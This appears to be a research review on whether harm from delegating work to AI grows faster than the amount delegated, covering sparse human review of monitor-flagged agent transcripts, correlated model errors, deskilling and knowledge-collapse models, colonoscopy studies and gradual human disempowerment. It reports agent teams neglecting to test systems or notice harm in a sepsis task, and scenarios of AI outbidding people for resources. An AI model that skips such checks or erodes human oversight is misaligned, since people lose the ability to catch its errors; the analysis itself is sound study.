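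Some AI companies may already be close to that point, because people review so little of their agents' work that the share can't fall much further. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the records of its internal coding agents' work for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, which the paper estimates is 0.0001 percent of agent activity or less. Human review probably catches more than these percentages suggest, because the monitors select which cases people see.

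### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when output outgrew review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they began using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

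Among developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues credit AI with raising the number to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

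For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. If unreviewed errors caused all the harm and only people could catch them, harm per pull request would have almost tripled even if errors didn't spread, and risen 3.7-fold with β at 1.5.

But the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, each developer's reverts had risen 1.4-fold while their pull requests had risen 1.8-fold. If reverts measure harm, the damage elasticity is about 0.6, which would make the damage curve concave. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks.

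This is evidence against harm rising steeply as output doubles, and it suggests that AI review can replace at least some of what human reviewers did. It is weaker evidence about harm that appears more slowly. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that a growing number of changes dilutes the share that are reverted. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were reading the code. The company was unusually well prepared for AI. People also still reviewed two-thirds of its changes, so the result can't show what happens when they review almost none.

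### Many decisions by one model

Even if no error passes from one decision to another, a shared model can make many decisions go wrong together. Let σ² be the variance of the error in each decision, a measure of how widely the error scatters around its mean, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. The variance of the summed error of n decisions is the sum of the n separate variances plus a term for every pair:

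nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The next decision adds σ²(1 + 2nρ) to the total variance. This is its own variance plus twice its covariance with each of the n decisions already made. For 100 decisions with σ² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Total variance | Average per decision | Added by the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 1.99 | 3 |
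| 0.1 | 1,090 | 10.9 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 4,060 | 40.6 | 81 |

If errors are unrelated, every decision adds the same amount of harm. With a correlation of 0.1, the next decision adds 21, almost twice the average of 10.9. Even a tiny correlation matters if there are enough decisions. With a million decisions and a correlation of 0.001, the average is about 1,001 and the next decision adds 2,001.

Variance is a fair measure of harm if errors average zero and harm rises with the square of their sum. For example, a lender might cover a small loss from its reserves, while a loss twice as large would do four times the damage. If errors tend to lean one way, as when AI systems vote as a bloc, expected harm also includes the square of the errors' expected sum, which is convex in the number of decisions even if the errors are uncorrelated.

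In other cases, correlation between errors adds no expected harm. If each wrongly refused borrower suffers the same loss whatever happens to the others, the expected total is the sum of the individual expected losses. If harm levels off, as when a laundry has already closed and more smoke does it no further damage, concentrating errors can even reduce the expected total.

Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If their rankings are unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants get no interview, but if all the employers use the same ranking, 75 percent get none. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using real CVs and job descriptions and a randomly chosen language model for each employer. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable, since every employer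 was filling the same job. The number of interviews is the same in all three cases, so similar rankings do extra harm only if being rejected everywhere is worse than the same number of rejections spread among more people.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of correlated choices. Groups of nine agents had to complete eight jobs and choose where to send their requests. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, while in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers. Agents running a model called Sol chose the most popular option about equally often in the two conditions, in 160 and 158 of 216 requests. But groups finished an average of 5.1 jobs when the agents shared a number and 7.25 when they did not. Agents running another model, Haiku, always chose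 the same option, so the numbers made no difference.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even when different companies had built them.

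Combining models therefore helps less than one would expect from their number. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate and found an average error correlation of 0.39. Nine models with that correlation count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The divisor is the factor that multiplies the variance in the earlier formula. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimates 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes for the models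 and 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

Copies of a single model can make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that use the same model, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measured error as forecast minus outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Spiro found no detectable influence of the models' errors on human forecasts made after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

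Using models from different families may do little to reduce shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read 15 open-weight models' judgements of claims from their internal activity. In one version, errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within them. In another version, the share was higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

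A more accurate model can reduce shared errors more than a less similar one. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 20 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering p to 15 percent while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8 percent.

Researchers also dispute how much more models agree than one should expect. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two large sets of test results that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they also show that this method can hide a blind spot that all the models share, because the questions it affects look hard.

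Models may fail together because they are alike or because the questions are hard. The total harm is the same either way, but the cause matters when comparing models with the people they replace. If people would also have failed on the hard questions, delegating those decisions adds less correlation than the raw figures suggest.

All these studies compare answers to the same question, so they fit the case of 20 employers assessing one applicant. They don't measure the correlation that the variance formula uses when one bank's model assesses 100 different borrowers. That correlation could be far below 0.39, but the table shows that even a correlation of 0.01 would make the next decision add three times as much variance as an independent decision would.

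The average correlation between pairs of models also doesn't determine how often all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on about 5 percent of the questions in a maths test, but on none of the 130 questions in a science test.

### Why agents in teams check less

Agents can also do more harm together because each one leaves the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, but no solution could meet both, so the agents had to choose.

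With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams did 3 to 17 points worse than single agents, with the smallest gap for Mythos Preview.

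Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work and were less likely than a single agent to test the whole system, notice harm and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but explained the gap less clearly in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification.

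These results suggest that adding agents can reduce checking even when nobody is short of time. But the main tests compared only one agent with nine, so they can't show whether the ninth agent adds more harm than the second.

### One shared agent or many separate ones

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did vary team size, testing agents that worked for different users but shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet, even the total number of active agents fell, from about 2.6 to 1.6 per team. Larger teams also scored lower, but they faced different scenarios from the smaller ones, so team size may not explain the whole difference.

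A single agent serving every user usually did better than separate agents. For the computing budget, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30 percent for separate agents that could exchange messages. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 percent. When users shared a food order or a booking, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

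This complicates the idea that sharing is always worse, but it doesn't contradict the variance formula. The study compared one agent with several running on the same model, not with several running on different models. A single agent can see all the requests and settle conflicts between them, which matters when decisions draw on the same budget. When decisions are separate, as with loans to unrelated borrowers, there is less to coordinate, and a shared mistake can still affect them all.

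Better instructions sometimes removed the disadvantage of separate agents. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent, which did not receive the extra instructions, succeeded 84.3 percent of the time. At least in that setting, the harm from adding agents depended on how people organised them as well as how many there were.

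## Does the loss of human skill and knowledge make later delegations costlier?

Later delegations may do more harm if people lose the skills needed to manage without AI. Someone who stops making a kind of decision gradually loses the ability to make it, to notice when an AI system gets it wrong, and to take over when the system fails. With each further delegation, there is then less human skill to fall back on. A firm that is short of reviewers can hire more, but only if people elsewhere have kept the skill.

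Suppose AI makes a share q of the decisions in some field and gets one in a hundred of them wrong, and people catch a share k of these mistakes. Its uncaught mistakes then make up 0.01 × q(1 − k) of all decisions. How this share grows with q depends on how k falls as people get less practice.

| How the share caught changes | k | Harm is proportional to | Marginal ÷ average at q = 0.2 | At q = 0.8 |
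|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.5 | q | 1 | 1 |
| Falls steadily | 1 − q | q² | 2 | 2 |
| Holds up, then falls fast | 1 − q² | q³ | 3 | 3 |
| Falls fast, then levels off | (1 − q)² | 2q² − q³ | 1.9 | 1.3 |

In the second row, another delegated decision does twice the average harm. Half of this harm comes from the chance that nobody catches a mistake in that decision, and half from people getting slightly worse at catching mistakes in all the others. Marginal harm exceeds average harm whenever skill falls with delegation, but the size of the gap depends on how skill falls.

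More reliable AI can still leave more mistakes uncaught if people lose the skill to catch them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who keep their skills by doing part of the work themselves. When AI fails less often, the firm needs those skills less, but workers also get less practice, so they must do more of the work to stay as skilled. If AI's mistakes fell from 100 to 50 a year while the share that people caught fell from 90 to 50 percent, uncaught mistakes would rise from 10 to 25 a year.

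### Ability and debt

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, builds a model of this process with two quantities for each person. Cognitive capital, K, is the ability to reason, check work and apply knowledge to new problems without help. Cognitive debt, B, is the accumulated work that a person produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. If a is the share of demanding mental steps that the person leaves to AI, the two change as follows:

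next period's K = (1 − δ)K + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

next period's B = (1 + r)B + d(a) − ρx.

Ability fades at the rate δ and grows through unaided work, ℓ(1 − a). Debt grows at the rate r because existing gaps in understanding make new ones more likely. Each period's reliance adds a further d(a). Deliberate practice, x, raises ability and reduces debt. Meng calls the ratio of debt to ability, B/K, leverage, by analogy with a borrower's debt relative to their own money.

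In Meng's simulation, ability fades by 4 percent a period and debt grows by 10 percent. The next table uses those two rates, but its other numbers are invented. Ability (a) starts at 1 and debt at zero, nobody practises, and unaided work adds 0.04(1 − a) to ability. New debt is 0.01 a period when AI does half the steps. When AI does all of them, new debt is 0.02 a period if debt is proportional and 0.04 if it is convex.

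| Periods | Ratio, AI does half | Ratio, AI does all, proportional debt | Ratio, AI does all, convex debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 2.59 | 5.18 |

After ten periods, doubling reliance multiplies the ratio of debt to ability by 2.5 if debt is proportional to reliance, because debt doubles while ability falls, and by five if debt is convex. Meng assumes convex debt, arguing that further reliance increasingly replaces higher-order reasoning, but does not measure the convexity.

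The ratio also rises fourfold between the tenth and twentieth periods when reliance stays at half, so harm in this model depends on how long people have relied on AI as well as how much they rely on it now. Catching up also gets harder, because after ten periods at half reliance people need 2.6 times as much practice as at the start just to stop the debt growing.

People may not notice the danger while nothing goes wrong. In Meng's model, they estimate the chance of a crisis from how often crises have happened, so each quiet period makes them less worried and more willing to rely on AI. If their estimate starts at 30 percent and each quiet year lowers it by a tenth, it falls to about 10 percent after ten quiet years, even as the ratio and the true risk rise. Meng names this pattern after the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how financial systems become fragile. The pattern depends on this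 naive way of learning, and Meng acknowledges that someone who understood the system and tracked the ratio wouldn't necessarily become less worried.

### The loss from a crisis

A crisis in this model is any event that forces people to work without reliable AI, such as an outage or a problem unlike those the system has seen. The expected loss is its probability times its severity:

expected loss = Π(B/K, M) × κ × average of max(0, zB − V(K)).

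The probability Π rises with the ratio and with M, the concentration of the AI market, because people who use the same system are more likely to face the same failure. Severity depends on the size of the shock, z, and on how far the debt the shock exposes exceeds V(K), society's capacity to find and correct AI's errors. The factor κ converts the excess into lost output.

An example with K, z, κ and V(K) fixed at 1 shows the shape. Severity is then the ratio minus 1. For the probability, the example uses one version of Meng's formula, 1 − e^(−0.1 × ratio²).

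| Ratio B/K | Probability of a crisis | Severity | Expected loss | Marginal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80% | 3 | 2.39 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 7 | 6.99 | 1.02 |

No loss occurs until the ratio passes 1, the fragility threshold in this example. Above 1, each increase in the ratio makes a crisis more likely and more severe, so the marginal loss rises quickly. Once a crisis is almost certain, only its severity can increase, and the loss curve becomes nearly straight.

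Meng assumes part of this convexity and derives the rest. The assumptions are that new debt rises faster than reliance, and that the probability of a crisis rises with the ratio at a rate that never slows. The second assumption can't hold everywhere, because a probability can't exceed 1. Meng then shows that severity is convex because, in the model, a shock does no damage until the debt exceeds society's capacity to correct errors. From this, Meng concludes only that expected loss is convex near the threshold. In an appendix, Meng adds that expected loss can be convex everywhere under the formula used in the table, but the marginal loss in the table falls from 1.28 to 1.02.

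### Meng's tax on AI use

Users in this model ignore three costs that their reliance on AI imposes on others, and Meng proposes a tax equal to their sum:

tax = β × Π′ × (dΩ/dA) × loss in a crisis + β × (μₛ − μₚ) × ℓ′ + χ × K × G′.

The first term covers the added risk of a crisis. Ω is society's ratio of debt to ability, and A is its average reliance on AI. The term multiplies the effect of A on Ω, the effect of Ω on the probability of a crisis, and the loss if a crisis comes. The second term covers the loss of a shared ability to check AI. Unaided ability is worth μₛ to society but only μₚ to the person who has it, and ℓ′ is the learning lost to a little more reliance. The third term covers competition. When AI raises one worker's output by K × G′, others must keep up or face a penalty, χ. The weight β discounts the two future losses.

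Like an efficient road toll, the tax depends on marginal harm at the best level of use rather than the current one. Meng concludes that it should rise with society's ratio, with market concentration, and during quiet periods, when people feel safest. The paper's other remedies include professional exams without AI and limits on market concentration.

But the first term doesn't always rise with the ratio. In the table's example, the ratio's effect on the probability of a crisis, multiplied by the loss in a crisis, is 0.27 at a ratio of 2 and 0.48 at 4, but only 0.02 at 8. Unless AI use had a much larger effect on the ratio by then, this part of the tax would fall almost to zero when a severe crisis was nearly certain. As with other damage curves that flatten, society would then have to compare the total harm at its present ratio with the total at a much lower one.

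Meng also describes how an AI failure can lead people to use AI more. An accountant who finds an error in AI-prepared accounts the day before a deadline may ask AI to fix it instead of relearning how to do the work. In the model, people respond this way if keeping up output now is worth more to them than rebuilding their skill. If their practice then falls short of the new debt, the ratio keeps rising and the next crisis is at least as bad. Each delegation leads to others, so its total harm is greater than its direct harm, as with the earlier multiplier. This response isn't inevitable, because people with less skill also get less out of AI in the model and so have less reason to use more of it.

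In the model, AI multiplies a person's ability, so skilled people gain most from it, use it more and lose their skill faster. They can end up less able than people who started behind them. But Meng notes that the pattern reverses if AI helps less skilled workers more. In one study of customer support, the gains were largest for less experienced workers.

Meng labels the paper preliminary and doesn't fit the model to data. Meng shows how lost skill could make harm convex, but doesn't estimate where the threshold lies or how close any society is to it.

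### When shared knowledge runs down

A person's reliance on AI can also reduce what other people know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with one patient. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient well, while the addition to general knowledge mostly benefits others.

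Let X measure how precise a community's general knowledge is, e the effort each person makes, and I the size of the community that pools its knowledge. Then

next period's X = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)].

Effort adds λIe to the stock, and changes in the world, Σ², make some of it out of date, as when new diseases appear and old treatments stop working. If nobody makes an effort, the stock shrinks towards zero.

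In this model, AI advises people on their own cases. The more accurate the advice, the less people gain from working a case out themselves, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge. General knowledge increases effort, because people who understand a subject can make better use of what they learn about a case. The model assumes that knowledge of a case is worth nothing to someone with no general knowledge.

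Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage fall in effort when its reward falls by one percent. Suppose the stock of general knowledge is already small and falls to a tenth of its size. The effort needed to maintain it then falls to a hundredth of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort only to a tenth, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to a thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

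Below that line, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock always settles at a positive level. Above it, there can be two stable outcomes, a high stock and zero. A community ends up at the high stock if it starts above a dividing level between the two, and at zero if it starts below. As AI becomes more accurate, the high stock falls and the dividing level rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting stock.

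The harm from one more person relying on AI depends on how close the community's knowledge is to the dividing level. If the community is near the high stock and four-fifths of any shortfall carries over to the next period, one unit of lost knowledge adds up to a total loss of five unit-periods, by the same sum as for acts that lead to further acts. Near the dividing level, a shortfall grows instead. If it grows by a fifth each period, one lost unit becomes about six after ten periods, and it may determine whether the community returns to the high stock or moves away from it.

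Below the dividing level, one more person's reliance doesn't change the eventual outcome, because the stock of general knowledge is heading for zero anyway. It still does harm during the decline, since each bit of general knowledge is more valuable when little is left. A large group of people who resumed learning together could lift the stock back above the dividing level, though no single person could.

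### Accuracy and the amount of use

The collapse in the model depends on the accuracy of AI, not on the number of decisions that people delegate. Everyone in the model receives AI's advice, and better advice reduces effort. The harm from delegating a given share of decisions could therefore rise when a company releases a better AI system, and a curve that plots harm against the delegation share alone would not show this increase.

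Better advice also has benefits, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that wellbeing rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. They propose suppressing the advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently capping its accuracy at the level where wellbeing peaks. By their formulas, in very large communities where collapse is possible, that level is more than 80 percent of the critical accuracy. This leaves little room for error in setting the cap, and nobody has measured the critical accuracy.

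In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), by contrast, the threshold is a level of intensity of AI use. Capable people can stay capable below that level, but above it their capacity to adapt falls to zero, however high it starts. At a given level of capacity, each extra unit of AI use slows the growth of capacity by the same amount. Because this immediate effect is linear, the threshold comes entirely from the way capacity supports its own growth.

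The results therefore depend heavily on the assumptions about feedback. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to either strengthen or weaken human reasoning. In one version of the model, the healthy state disappears once reasoning contributes too little to knowledge. In another, ability settles into repeated rises and falls. The paper treats the idea that AI could cause irreversible decline as a hypothesis and an open empirical question.

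### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people who stop learning impose a cost on others, but make five criticisms of the collapse model. They object that it

- fixes the kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can't count new skills that people develop by working with AI
- assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge
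- depends on an elasticity of effort that nobody has measured
- resembles earlier alarms about writing, printing and calculators that proved wrong
- recommends limits on accuracy that no company would choose and few governments could enforce.

The second criticism describes the world well. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has added to what all biologists know. But Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the criticism in extensions of their model. When AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, the stock of that knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still lowers it. When AI also helps people pool what they learn, knowledge still runs down as accuracy grows without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough.

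A better AI system may give more accurate advice, which lowers the stock of general knowledge in the extended model, and also make more discoveries, which raises it. These extensions don't establish which effect is larger as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy and point out that the stock could then rise. Which effect is larger probably depends on the field, since AI can check its own work more easily in mathematics than in a field such as social work, where success is hard to define.

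Pooling can also do harm. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system worsens it in at least one respect.

The elasticity's most important effect is on whether collapse is possible. Doctors and lawyers must train and qualify even if AI gives good advice, so their effort may respond little to its reward. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) says that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it. Where people learn only for the immediate reward, effort could respond much more. A single elasticity for the whole economy would hide these differences.

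Past false alarms about mental decline are weaker evidence. They give a reason to doubt any new prediction of decline, but they were about tools such as writing and calculators, which left most of the reasoning to people. Kallel and El Louadi themselves note that AI can replace the reasoning too.

Robbins makes a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. The collapse model assumes that everyone is alike and learns only for their own decisions, but real communities include older experts whose work is to pass on what they know. AI's advice on individual cases doesn't remove their reason to teach, so they keep adding to general knowledge even when younger people make little effort. Robbins compares this to the fixed contribution from AI in the extended model, which makes a total loss of knowledge impossible.

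This is a good reason to doubt that knowledge would fall to zero, but it doesn't rule out a large and lasting fall. In the extended model, a low level of knowledge can still be stable, and more accurate advice still lowers it. Older experts also gained much of their judgement by making decisions when they were young. If young people now leave those decisions to AI, there may be fewer such experts in thirty years.

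Some data fit the first step of the collapse model. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may be discussing the same problems in private, and the study didn't measure what programmers know.

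Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing the model by checking whether AI's advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing knowledge. That test wouldn't settle whether the model is right, because the original model holds the accuracy of AI's advice constant while people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

### Have people lost skill?

The most direct field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), according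 to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so doctors may have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

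A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

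| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six doctors found polyps less often afterwards, five more often, and two about as often. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap and the studies counted different growths, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

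Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, and it would do much less harm than a permanent one if skill returns when people take the work back. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues cite a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection stayed steady for three years after AI was introduced.

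Experiments outside medicine show that even brief help from AI can lower unaided performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading test in which only some participants had AI help at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, people who had used it solved 76 percent and the others 89 percent. Those who had used AI also skipped more problems. Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that AI caused the difference. Earlier experiments with mathematics problems gave similar results. But the test came straight after the help, so people may have lost momentum or motivation rather than skill.

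Longer studies are few and small. Jolakoski and colleagues describe one in which Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who used a language model remembered less of their own essays and showed weaker connectivity between brain areas while writing. Jolakoski and colleagues note that this doesn't establish lasting damage.

### Why two points cannot show a curve

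None of these studies can show whether each additional delegation erodes more skill than the one before. A before-and-after comparison measures skill at only two levels of use, and a straight line, a convex curve or a concave curve can all pass through two points.

After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors used it in 734 of 1,382 colonoscopies, or 53 percent. Suppose that AI caused the whole 6-point fall in doctors' unaided detection rate, that doctors originally caught 80 percent of the growths AI missed, and that this share fell in proportion to the unaided rate. The next table gives the results for three shapes of skill loss that all fit the measured fall.

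| Skill loss grows with | Fall in detection if doctors always used AI | Marginal ÷ average harm at 53% use |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of use | 8 points | 1.2 |
| Use | 11 points | 1.5 |
| Square of use | 21 points | 1.9 |

In all three cases, using AI in one more colonoscopy does more harm than the average AI-assisted colonoscopy, by about 20 to 90 percent depending on the case. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to measure unaided skill at a third level of AI use, for example at centres where AI assists one procedure in five.

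## Does people's shrinking bargaining power make later delegations costlier?

People's shrinking bargaining power could make later delegations more harmful, but models of bargaining power differ on whether the loss comes mostly early, mostly late or evenly. People can keep all their skills and still lose influence if nobody needs those skills. An employer that depends on its staff has to listen when they threaten to strike. If AI systems can do the work instead, the employer can ignore the threat, even if the staff are as capable as before.

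### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures depend on human labour and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter more than such deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

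In the economy, people earn wages, and firms decide what to produce based on what people buy. Labour receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could be in a similar position.

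Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a loss in one system weakens people's defences in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against limits and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If the state pays an income to everyone who has lost work to AI, they become dependent on the state at the same time as it stops needing their taxes.

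They describe one outcome in which people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces, and another in which people eventually struggle to meet basic needs because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

### What the argument implies about the curve

Kulveit and colleagues don't give a harm curve. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as a research question, and suggest tracking metrics such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

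Mutual reinforcement between the three systems doesn't by itself make the curve convex. Suppose delegation directly removes an amount d of people's influence in each system, and each system also loses a fifth of whatever each of the other two loses. The total loss in each is then

L = d + 0.2L + 0.2L, so L = d/0.6, or about 1.67d.

Reinforcement increases the loss by two-thirds at every level of delegation. If the direct loss is proportional to delegation, so is the total loss. Later delegations would then do more damage than earlier ones only if the spillover became stronger as delegation increased, for example if companies could capture a government only after becoming rich enough.

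The shape also depends on whether one working system can protect people when the others fail. Let q be the chance that a given system stops responding to people, and suppose for now that the three fail independently.

| Chance that each system fails | Chance of disempowerment if all three must fail | Chance if one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

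If harm requires all three systems to fail, and each fails independently with probability q, the chance of harm is q³, and a small increase in q adds three times the average harm per unit of q. If one failure is enough, the curve is concave, and at q = 0.8 a small increase adds only about a tenth of the average. If the systems always failed together, the chance would be q in both cases, and the curve would be a straight line. So when all three must fail, the more strongly a failure in one system brings down the others, the less protection people get from having three, and the less convex the curve becomes.

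### Wages that rise before they fall

Economists have made the labour part of the argument more precise. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks. People can do all of these tasks, while machines can do only the simpler ones until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when they can do the rest too. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another, just as extra tyres don't make up for a missing engine.

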